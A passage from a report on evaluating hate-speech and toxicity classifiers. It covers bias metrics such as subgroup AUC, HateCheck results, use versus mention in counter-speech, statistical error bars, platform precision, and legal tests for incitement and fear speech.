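The result depends on the threshold, so two testers can get different answers from the same classifier. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, avoided this by using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 means every harmful text scores higher than every benign one, and guessing gives 0.5. Unlike the share of pairs ranked correctly, AUC also compares texts from different pairs. In the two-pair example above, it is 0.75, because the harmful text at 0.45 scores below the benign one at 0.85.

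Borkan and colleagues compute AUC on three combinations of the four cells. Their subgroups are comments that mention a particular identity, but the method works for any trigger word. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) applies it to 120 terms.

| Measure | Harmful texts | Benign texts | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | With the word | With the word | Trouble telling harm from harmlessness when both contain the word |
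| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Without the word | With the word | Over-flagging of benign texts with the word |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | With the word | Without the word | Under-flagging of harmful texts with the word |

The first version of Perspective's toxicity model shows why the first measure isn't enough. Borkan and colleagues tested it on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates. For sentences containing "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the model ranked toxic sentences above non-toxic ones almost perfectly. But the BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The BPSN AUC was 0.91 in a later version that Google had trained to reduce this bias.

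They also introduced the average equality gap, which compares benign texts only with other benign texts, and harmful texts only with other harmful ones. It is the probability that a text with the word scores higher than a text of the same kind without it, minus 0.5. Zero is ideal, and the limits are −0.5 and 0.5. For benign sentences with "homosexual", the gap was 0.5 in the first version and 0.45 in the later one, so even after retraining, a benign sentence with the word outscored one without it about 95% of the time. Retraining had mostly stopped benign sentences with the word from outscoring harmful ones, but it had hardly changed how they compared with other benign sentences.

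### Other reasons for failing a pair

A classifier that over-flags mainly texts with trigger words may be following keywords, or it may handle negation poorly. A classifier that handles negation poorly might correctly pass "Some people egged the mayor's car last night" but wrongly flag "Nobody should egg the mayor's car on Saturday." A keyword follower would flag both. Evaluators can tell the two apart by comparing error rates on several kinds of benign partner, some with a negation and some with a report, a quotation or a past tense. Some harmful texts should also contain a negation, such as "Don't let the warden drive home on four good tyres", so that negation alone doesn't mark a text as benign.

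Negation causes errors. According to *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), inserting "not" barely changes Perspective's toxicity score. That alone doesn't establish the cause, since a model that only adds up word weights would behave the same way. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) covers a related task, forecasting how people who post hate will react to counter-speech (speech that opposes hate). In its error analysis of a model, negation accounted for 23% of mistakes and rhetorical questions for 49%.

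A classifier can also fail because it applies a different policy from the test's. All four of Wang and Song's models mislabelled the same 26 HateCheck posts, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Twenty-four of these posts were abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck doesn't protect, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels them non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group, but the models flagged them. This pattern seems to reflect a broader definition of hate more than a reaction to particular words.

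The obvious check is to give the classifier the test's policy and see whether the errors disappear. If the classifier can't take a written policy, annotators can relabel the texts according to its own policy. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate to the prompt and reran the statements about seven protected groups. They didn't rerun the 24 abusive posts, so we don't know whether the definition would fix those errors. One model, Hy4 Preview, had missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. With the definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the difference was still 6.7 points, and the drop could be due to chance. The missing definition was therefore probably not the main cause. Adding it did raise Hy4's excess misses for immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention, from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

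A more demanding check keeps the text the same and changes the rule. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had four language models judge each text under three rules, covering offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks the intent rule but not the instructions rule, because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 flagged it under both. A classifier that ignores the rule gives the same answer under every rule, so it will get at least one wrong whenever the correct answers differ.

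On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the models got both answers right for only 6% to 17% of the texts on which the intent and instruction rules disagreed. Random guessing would give 25%, so the models often gave the same answer under both rules. The labels came from GPT-4.1's ratings of each text and are less certain than human labels, but in a sample of 200, a majority of five annotators agreed with 82% to 98% of them, depending on the rule. The result shows that the models often failed to apply the rule they were given, but they could have been responding to the topic or the writer's apparent intent rather than keywords.

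Changing the threshold can distinguish a low threshold from the other causes, but it often can't make up for a different policy. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled the same 2,000 chatbot prompts under a strict, a moderate and a loose policy, and chose a new threshold for each. The F1 of Qwen3Guard, a guard model, still fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one. Part of this drop occurred because F1 tends to fall when harmful texts are rarer, and half the prompts were harmful under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. Flagging every prompt would score 66.7 under the strict policy and 40 under the loose one. But FlexGuard, which Ding and colleagues trained to grade severity, fell only from 84.0 to 78.3 on the same prompts, so Qwen3Guard's drop is probably also due to its scores tracking severity less well.

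### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose a classifier has a pair accuracy of 60% on 100 pairs. Another 100 pairs from the same source would probably give a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula for this uncertainty, where p is the share of correct items and n is their number:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

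The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points, either way, so it runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Halving that margin takes four times as many pairs, and a margin of 3 points takes about 1,000 pairs. The sample size n is the number of pairs, not texts, because pair accuracy gives one result per pair.

The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. Suppose the 100 pairs come from ten templates, each filled with ten different names, and the classifier always treats the ten versions of a template alike. The test then contains only ten independent results, and the margin is about 30 points. Miller recommends treating related items as a cluster, and found that this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard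 errors 40% to 60% too small.

Two classifiers are easier to compare when both are tested on the same pairs. Suppose one gets 60 of 100 pairs right and the other gets 50. If they were tested on different pairs, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 14 points, so chance could explain the difference. Now suppose they were tested on the same pairs, and the better classifier got 12 right that the other missed, and missed only two that the other got right. The margin of error is then about 7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever both models answer the same questions.

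More pairs make a score more precise, but they can't make up for a narrow choice of topics. The HateCheck paper gives a similar warning about good results on its own test.

### From the test to the platform

A platform also needs to know how many of its flags will be wrong. Suppose the classifier from the start of this section checks a million posts, of which 1% are harmful, and catches 90% of the harmful ones. Of the benign posts, 2% are hard negatives, and the classifier flags 40% of them, as it did in the test. It flags 0.5% of the other benign posts.

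| Kind of post | Posts | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Hard negative | 19,800 | 40% | 7,920 |
| Other benign | 970,200 | 0.5% | 4,851 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 21,771 |

The classifier's precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually harmful, is 9,000 ÷ 21,771, or about 41%. Hard negatives make up under 2% of all posts but about 62% of the false alarms. If better training cut the error rate on hard negatives from 40% to 20%, precision would rise to about 51%.

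The test on pairs can't show how common hard negatives are on the platform. If they made up 0.2% of benign posts instead of 2%, precision would be about 61% and they would cause only 14% of the false alarms, but pair accuracy would be the same. The 40% may not hold on the platform either, because test builders often choose unusually difficult texts. To estimate these figures, a platform has to label a random sample of its own posts.

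*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for Twitter. Its annotators labelled 240,000 tweets chosen at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The classifiers tested had an average precision (precision averaged over thresholds) of 87.2% on HateCheck but only 9.4% on the random tweets. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because random scoring would get an average precision of roughly the share of hateful posts, which is well over half in HateCheck and under 1% on Twitter. But 9.4% still means a platform using these classifiers would have to choose between many false alarms and many missed posts.

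Hard negatives were a large part of the problem. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample of 20,000 were offensive but not hateful. Some of the neutral tweets near the top mentioned other people's hate, such as a question about whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Tonneau and colleagues estimated that people would have had to review at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million English tweets a day, to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones with the best public classifiers of the time.

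## Do classifiers react to slurs, identity words and quoted hate?

In 2017, a toxicity model gave a high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". The model came from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, which had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the mistake to those comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic ones but only 0.5% of comments overall. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that was also true of the training data, the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic was

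0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 58%

The model had learned a real pattern in its data, where a comment containing the word "gay" was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. As a neural network, it could in principle have used the surrounding words, but the data contained too few benign uses of "gay" to require this.

To address this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia passages containing the affected words to the training data. They assumed that encyclopedia articles aren't toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5% of them. They also balanced the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. On template sentences such as "I am gay" and "I hate all gay people", filled with about 50 different identity words, the differences in false-positive rate between the words shrank by 29%. Adding 4,620 random passages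 instead made the differences slightly larger, so the gain didn't come from having more data. On ordinary comments, the model's AUC was 0.960 before the change and 0.959 after it, so testing only on those comments would have revealed neither the problem nor the improvement.

Who suffers from such a bias depends on how the platform uses the scores. If it removes high-scoring comments, people can't easily discuss being gay. But if moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" will appear sooner than the rest.

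### How HateCheck works

Identity words are only one kind of trigger. In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) set out to test many kinds. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that deal with online hate. Most of these employees had been targets of it themselves. One said that when people quote a hateful remark to call out its author, the quote can "get picked up by the system".

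The team drew up a list of 59 functions from the interviews and earlier research. A function here is one kind of text that a classifier should label correctly, such as hate phrased as a question. They dropped functions that depend on images, other languages or the rest of a conversation, as well as those on which people disagree, such as jokes. That left 29 functions, 18 hateful and 11 benign.

The researchers wrote the benign texts to contrast with hateful ones while changing as little as possible. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Most texts come from templates filled in with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A text counts as hateful only if it abuses a protected group or abuses people for belonging to one.

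Five annotators labelled each of the 3,901 texts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. On 22 texts, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. The team removed these and all other texts from the same templates, which left 2,563 hateful and 1,165 benign texts, or 3,728 in total.

### What four systems got wrong

In the winter of 2020–21, Röttger and colleagues tested four systems. Two were BERT models they had trained, one on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000. The other two were commercial systems, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. For Perspective they used the "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5, and for SiftNinja the hate-speech label. The table shows the percentage of texts that each system labelled correctly.

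| Kind of text | Correct label | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All benign texts | Benign | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless profanity | Benign | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
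| Reclaimed slurs | Benign | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hate with a negation | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate | Benign | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral mention of a group | Benign | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise of a group | Benign | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Benign | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

SiftNinja has the best scores on most of the benign rows, but they mean little because it caught only 9% of the hate. A program that passed every text would score 100% on the benign rows. The average of SiftNinja's accuracy on hateful and benign texts is 48%, slightly worse than guessing. The texts it flagged suggest that it uses something like a word list. It caught half of the hate that contained slurs and less than a quarter of every other kind, and it flagged 82% of the reclaimed slurs. It also flagged 20% of the counter-speech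 that quoted hate, more than twice its rate for hateful texts.

The other three systems handled profanity well. Perspective flagged all the hateful texts with swear words and passed 98 of the 100 harmless ones, such as "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here", so it wasn't treating swearing as a sign of hate. But it flagged 72% of reclaimed uses of slurs and only 66% of hateful uses, although the comparison is rough because the two tests use different mixes of slurs. A classifier can therefore rely on keywords for slurs but not for profanity, and one that passes a test on profanity may still fail a test on slurs.

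Two BERT models with the same architecture treated individual slurs differently, so the tweets they were trained on must account for most of the difference. The model trained on 25,000 tweets passed 17 of 19 benign texts with a form of the N-word and all 15 with "bitch", but flagged all 47 with the other three slurs, which all refer to gay people. The model trained on 100,000 tweets flagged all 19 texts with the form of the N-word but passed 11 of the 15 with "queer".

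The labels in the smaller collection likely explain this. Kim (2025) notes in *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection* that the collection's annotators judged about 77% of the tweets offensive but not hateful. Röttger and colleagues treated these tweets as benign when they trained the model, so thousands of its benign examples were full of swearing. Kim also notes that the annotators tended to treat sexist words as merely offensive. Consistent with this, the model correctly labelled only 35% of the template texts about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups, although the texts differed only in the group they named.

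Negation gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut. HateCheck includes negation in both hateful texts, which deny that a group's lives matter, and benign ones, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", so the presence of a negation doesn't determine the label. Perspective flagged 96.4% of the hateful texts and 96.2% of the benign ones, so its decisions had almost nothing to do with how the negation changed the meaning. The same threshold let through nearly all the harmless profanity and 84% of neutral sentences like "I live with two Muslims", so a threshold that was too low overall can't explain the result.

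Perspective's results on neutral sentences also suggest that the problem Dixon and colleagues described had shrunk by 2020, at least in Jigsaw's own product. But Perspective still flagged 46% of the sentences that praised a group, and the BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets flagged 79% of the neutral sentences.

### What HateCheck leaves out

HateCheck tests negation in both hateful and non-hateful sentences, but it doesn't do the same for quotation. All of its quotations come from people who object to the hate they quote, and none of its 18 hateful functions covers someone who quotes hate and agrees with it. A classifier that allowed anything in quotation marks would therefore do very well on the counter-speech test, but users could get hateful posts past it by adding quotation marks.

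Odd spellings have the opposite problem, because they occur only in HateCheck's hateful texts. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on HateCheck texts and compared its predictions before and after for a real tweet that asked for a scholarship with a space between every letter. The model's estimated probability that the tweet was benign fell from 98% to 1%. HateCheck includes spaced-out letters only as a way to disguise hate, and the model had learned to treat them as hateful.

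That tweet was part of a larger experiment in which the researchers left some HateCheck texts out of the training data and tested the model on them. When they left out one target group or one function, the model still improved on it, but related texts remained in the training data. For instance, a model tested on negated hate could still learn from hateful sentences with a negation. When the researchers left out a whole class of related functions, such as everything to do with negation, training brought no improvement on that class. Scores on ordinary tweets fell, so training on HateCheck can greatly improve a model's HateCheck score while making it a worse classifier.

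Some of the benign labels also depend on HateCheck's definition of hate, as the abuse of individuals in Wang and Song's test showed. Kim and two colleagues relabelled 192 of the benign texts, along with 62 from a later extension, as hateful, offensive or clean. Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.62, well below the original 0.93, so people find it much harder to separate offensive texts from clean ones. In the revised suite, 379 of the 1,292 texts that aren't hateful count as offensive. Flagging those could be correct under a broader policy, but flagging negated hate or counter-speech would still be an error, because few platforms would want to remove either.

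HateCheck is also limited to English, so *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended it to ten more languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and Polish, with 36,582 texts. Native speakers adapted the English examples rather than translating them word for word. The dataset omits reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages. The team then trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets and tested it on all ten languages. It correctly labelled between 10.0% (Hindi) and 43.6% (Mandarin) of negated hate, and between 10.3% (Arabic) and 61.4% (Polish) of counter-speech that quotes hate. Lack of training data in a language can't fully explain these errors, because the model scored 84.7 in macro-F1 on ordinary Spanish tweets but correctly labelled only about 35% of negated hate in Spanish.

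*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent extension that covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models produced most of the first translations, and native speakers corrected them. Three annotators then labelled each of 16,415 texts, and the team kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed with the intended label and saw no fault in the wording. The language models they tested had the most trouble with slang and also struggled with counter-speech.

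### Using a phrase and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Counter-speech often has to mention a hateful phrase to reject it.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it. They paired harmful statements with replies. In one pair, the reply to "Jews are born greedy" repeats those words and explains that the charge goes back to medieval stereotypes. Experts wrote the replies to hate. Other pairs matched false claims, many about COVID vaccines, with corrections. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by the statement and reply averaged 3.4 words. The pairs are much less closely matched than those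 in HateCheck, but the replies are closer to what people write in an argument.

The table shows how often each system flagged counter-speech as hateful and how often it missed the hate itself. Most figures have a margin of error of 5 to 10 points.

| System | Counter-speech flagged | Hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21% | 33% |
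| RoBERTa trained on hate speech | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

HateBERT, a BERT model with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 22% of the hate and 24% of the counter-speech replying to it, so its label didn't distinguish the two. GPT-4 was the best of the group, but when the researchers asked it directly whether a text used or mentioned hateful language, it mistook mention for use in 20% of the counter-speech.

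Across hate and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies where it had mistaken mention for use, and 5% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that this confusion leads to moderation errors. They may well be right, but it could also be that some replies are hard to interpret, which would make both mistakes more likely.

GPT-4 was more likely to pass a correction of a false claim if it contained strong words such as "fake" or "lying". It was more likely to wrongly flag corrections with words like "please", "vaccine" and "gene therapy". A polite explanation of why a vaccine isn't gene therapy was thus more likely to be flagged than a reply that called the claim a lie.

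Quotation marks didn't help either. Among replies to hate, GPT-4 flagged 29% of those with quotation marks and 7% of those without. The researchers suggest this is because people quote the worst language word for word. But the 29% could be just two replies out of seven, so this difference could be chance. The difference for misinformation, 25% against 10%, is less likely to be chance.

Error rates also varied by group. GPT-4 flagged 12% of counter-speech about Jewish people, 5% about Muslims and 1% about women. The identity word may not explain these gaps, because the texts differed in other ways too. For example, replies to antisemitism might be flagged more often because they repeat uglier claims than replies to sexism do.

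A better prompt removed most of GPT-4's false alarms. The full prompt included an explanation of the difference between use and mention, a statement that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, some examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. With it, the share of counter-speech that GPT-4 flagged fell from 8.89% to 1.55%, while the share of hate it caught fell from 80.00% to 77.61%. Either the examples or the explanation alone reduced false alarms to about 5%, with almost no loss of detection. For misinformation, the full prompt reduced false alarms from 10.2% to 4.2%.

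That is a good trade if hateful posters don't adapt. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction might let through harmful posts disguised as counter-speech. Their test couldn't measure this because none of its hateful statements were written to look like quotations. A fair test would add posts such as "I'm only repeating what everyone says about them", followed by the abuse.

### Newer language models on the same tests

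Negation became easier for language models before quotation did. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open models, Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5, under a range of definitions of hate, and reported their average errors on each HateCheck function. The table shows the percentage of benign texts flagged by two of these models, by Perspective in 2020, and by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which Wang and Song tested in September 2026.

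| Kind of benign text | Perspective, 2020 | Flan-T5, 2025 | Llama 3, 2025 | MiniMax, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 16 | not given | 8 | not given |
| Negated hate | 96 | 22 | 37 | not given |
| Reclaimed slurs | 72 | 48 | 71 | not given |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 84 | 85 | 94 | 16 |

Llama 3 allowed 94% of harmless profanity and 92% of neutral mentions of a group. It also correctly classified most of the negations that Perspective had misclassified. But it flagged nearly all the quoted hate, and Mistral flagged 77% of it.

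The four language models in Wang and Song's test did far better overall than Perspective did in 2020. Each model's accuracy on hateful texts and on benign texts averaged between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 69% for Perspective. Even the lowest-scoring model could have wrongly flagged at most about 110 of HateCheck's 1,165 benign texts, whereas Perspective flagged about 600. The newer models must therefore have overcome most of the old failures, though all four come from Chinese developers and other models may behave differently.

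Part of the improvement may be due to the test, HateCheck. It has been public for more than five years, so its texts may be in the models' training data. The texts are also unambiguous and short, averaging nine words. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on real posts, where it scored between 67 and 90 in macro-F1 on five yes-or-no tests for hate, sexism or offensive language. Some of that shortfall will come from inconsistent labels in the tests.

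MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 HateCheck texts that quote hate to condemn it, at similar rates for all groups. Its explanations identified the phrase as a quotation but still described it as objectionable. If those explanations reflect how it decided, MiniMax detected the quotation and applied a stricter rule than HateCheck's, one that forbids anyone from repeating a derogatory phrase. Adding a sentence about quotations to the prompt might fix that, as it did for GPT-4. Sending uncertain cases to a human would not, because MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 on 84% of all its errors.

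The problem also affects researchers who use classifiers to grade chatbots. *DART* (2026) describes a way of training language models to acknowledge differences between groups where they matter. A hate detector gave the retrained model's answers higher scores, even on neutral mentions and counter-speech. It flagged 68% of the answers whose scores rose most, up from 28% before the retraining, and still flagged 46% after another model reworded them. *DART* attributes the increase to a flaw in the detector, since a correct answer often has to repeat a harmful claim to refute it. The researchers have an interest in that explanation, but a separate toxicity score fell for the same answers, which supports it.

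Identity words now seem to cause fewer false alarms than they once did. In Wang and Song's test, the model GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the benign texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Part of this gap comes from the choice of test texts, since 8 of the 13 false alarms on texts about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points.

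The remaining problem is missed hate, most often caused by the word "women". Hy4 Preview, the model with the largest gap, flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" as an attack on a group but passed the same sentence about women as personal dislike. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women but caught it against other groups. DeepSeek Flash and GLM passed a threat to murder "that woman" but flagged the same threat against "that trans person". These models identified the group but, judging by their explanations, treated the same sentence as a private quarrel when it was about a woman. A word filter would have given both sentences in each pair the same result, or flagged whichever contained a listed word.

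## Can classifiers tell a call to act from talk about it?

A news report can quote a call to violence in full without making one. Philosophers describe this difference using speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as urging, reporting or warning. J. L. Austin, the British philosopher who pioneered the idea, also separated what a speaker does from the effect on the audience. Someone who shouts "Run!" is giving an order, whether or not anyone runs.

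The invented texts below all concern a plan to drive seasonal fruit pickers out of a small town.

| Speech act | Text |
|---|---|
| Urging | "Meet at the bridge at eight. Tonight we drive the fruit pickers out." |
| Reporting | "A leaflet told people to meet at the bridge at eight tonight and drive the fruit pickers out." |
| Predicting | "I expect a crowd will meet at the bridge at eight and try to drive the fruit pickers out tonight." |
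| Warning | "Please tell the fruit pickers that a crowd plans to meet at the bridge at eight tonight and drive them out." |
| Condemning | "Anyone who goes to meet at the bridge at eight tonight to drive the fruit pickers out should be ashamed." |

All five contain "meet", "bridge", "tonight", "drive" and "fruit pickers", but only the first urges anyone to join in. Ordinary phrases such as "a leaflet told people" and "I expect" separate them.

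Grammar helps distinguish a call to act from talk about it, but it isn't a reliable guide. "Who's bringing the crowbars to the hostel tonight?" is a question that could also be a call to break in. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the singer Simon Bikindi drove through the countryside with a loudspeaker, asking people at the roadside whether they had killed the "snakes". Although this was grammatically a question about the past, an international court convicted him of inciting genocide, because people who heard it amid mass killings of Tutsi could not have mistaken his meaning.

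Sometimes the text gives no clue to the writer's intent. "The fruit pickers will be gone by morning" could be a prediction, a warning or a threat.

### What counts as incitement

International law requires states to ban the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred when it incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Experts convened by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) adopted the *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which proposes a six-factor test to help courts recognise such cases. Under later UN guidance, speech must meet all six factors to amount to a crime.

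| Factor | What a court considers | Can the text show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation at the time | No |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | Rarely |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite or was only passing something on | In part, through the wording |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the speech is, its style and its arguments | Yes |
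| Extent | How widely and often the speech circulated, and whether the audience had the means to act | No |
| Likelihood, including imminence | Whether the speech had a reasonable probability of leading to action | In part, if it names a time or place |

Suppose an anonymous account with three followers posts the call to meet at the bridge, and then the mayor reads it out on local radio. The words are the same, but the mayor's version is far more likely to bring out a crowd. A platform may have data on how many followers an account has and how fast a post is spreading, but a classifier that receives only the text can't use it.

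The Rabat test is deliberately strict because it sets the threshold for a crime. The Rabat Plan of Action also recognises speech that breaks no law but still threatens tolerance and respect for others, and a platform can choose to remove it. The label in a hard-negative pair should therefore follow the platform's rule. If the rule forbids urging people to drive out a group, an account with three followers breaks it by posting such a call, even if nobody acts on it. The Rabat test doesn't require the violence to happen either, only a real risk of it.

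Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, proposed a different test. It covers any expression that can increase the risk that an audience will commit or condone violence against another group. Its five elements are the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium. According to the project's practical guide, only two things are always necessary: inflammatory content and a susceptible audience. A classifier can look for inflammatory content in the text, but it needs other information to judge whether the audience is susceptible. The guide rules out a list of dangerous words because "the very same words can be highly inflammatory, or benign."

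Benesch's test doesn't require intent. *Defusing Hate* (2016), a guide from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, gives the example of a false rumour that a rival group is about to attack. Someone who believes the rumour and repeats it to protect the neighbours may not want to start a fight, but the rumour can still make violence against the group look like self-defence. A post repeating it could therefore fail the Rabat test for lack of intent and still count as dangerous speech.

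### Urgency

Urgency is a pragmatic cue that an audience should act soon. A writer can create it by naming a time ("tonight"), setting a deadline ("before the police get here") or claiming that a threat is approaching ("they're on their way"). Imminence is part of the Rabat test because a call to act tonight leaves less time to prevent harm. A claimed threat can also give the audience a reason for violence. In one version, which the Dangerous Speech Project calls "accusation in a mirror", speakers claim that the people they want to attack are planning to attack them.

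Emergency notices use the same devices, so urgency alone is not a sign of harm. A classifier that treats it as one might get the second half of this pair wrong:

- "Lock your doors. The fruit pickers are coming to our houses tonight to rob us. Pass this on now."
- "Open your doors. The fruit pickers are coming to our houses tonight because the hostel has flooded. Pass this on now."

A false alarm and a real emergency notice are harder to pair. "The dam has failed. Get to high ground within the hour and tell your neighbours" is a public service if the dam has failed and a dangerous hoax if it hasn't. Since the words are identical, a classifier that sees only the text must mislabel one of them. A test builder could supply the source and time of each message, or choose a hoax with suspicious wording, such as "Don't check with the council, they're hiding it."

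To measure how much urgency affects a classifier, a builder could write four texts, one for each combination of urgent or not urgent and harmful or harmless. All four could contain the same phrase, such as "drive the fruit pickers out".

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | "Tonight is our last chance. Go to the hostel and drive the fruit pickers out." | "The river is rising. Go to the hostel tonight and drive the fruit pickers out to the school." |
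| Not urgent | "One of these days we should go to the hostel and drive the fruit pickers out." | "When the hostel closes for repairs next spring, we should drive the fruit pickers out to the school." |

Under a rule that forbids any call to drive out a group, both texts on the left are violations. If a classifier flags the upper one but passes the lower one, it may be relying on the deadline. If it flags the upper text on the right but passes the lower one, urgency may be causing a false alarm. A single set of four is weak evidence because the texts also differ in other ways. The same pattern across hundreds of sets would be good evidence.

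The main datasets of fear speech, threats and incitement described below don't vary urgency in this way. They also don't cover scams, which often use false deadlines. Their results can suggest how classifiers handle posts with urgent language but can't isolate its effect.

### Fear speech

Fear speech tries to make people afraid of an ethnic, religious or other group. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) notes that people who write it often present it as reasoned caution while using it to create anxiety or urgency. It doesn't have to contain insults, so it is a good test of whether a classifier relies on offensive words.

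For *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), Saha, Garimella and colleagues collected messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics. They selected messages containing words for Muslims or Islam and had three people label each one. Of 4,782 distinct messages, 1,142 were fear speech. The other 3,640 included quotations from the Quran, news about religious schools and posts about festivals. Because every message contained a word from the same list, a classifier couldn't find fear speech just by looking for mentions of Muslims. However, the messages weren't matched in pairs, and fear speech contained more words about crime, weapons and fighting.

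Existing tools for finding hate speech detected fear speech only slightly better than chance. A list of hateful words used in India scored 0.53 in macro-F1 and a trained hate-speech model scored 0.49, while flagging messages by coin toss would have scored about 0.47. A platform couldn't rely on either tool to catch fear speech. Neither was built to find it, though, so these scores don't measure how well the tools detect hate speech.

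Saha and colleagues then trained classifiers on the new labels. The best one used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and had an AUC of 0.83 but a precision of only 51%. Its accuracy was 76%, which is also the share of distinct messages that weren't fear speech.

That classifier read the first 128 and last 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each message and had a macro-F1 of 0.71. A version that read the first 256 tokens scored 0.65. Fear-speech messages averaged 500 words, and some ended by asking readers to share them, so the ending may have contained useful cues. The gain could also have come from a better-calibrated threshold, since the AUC rose by only 0.01.

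The researchers examined 200 of the classifier's mistakes with LIME, a tool that estimates which words most affected a decision. Some decisions depended on common words that had nothing to do with fear. In others, the classifier had picked up the mention of Muslims but missed the attempt to frighten people. One message it missed began "Big breaking", described a murder and told readers "There is still time for all Hindus to stay organized". The message claimed that India would otherwise soon become like Pakistan, and asked people to share it because the media were supposedly hiding the story. Urgent wording therefore doesn't always trigger a flag, but this example can't show how much urgency affected other decisions.

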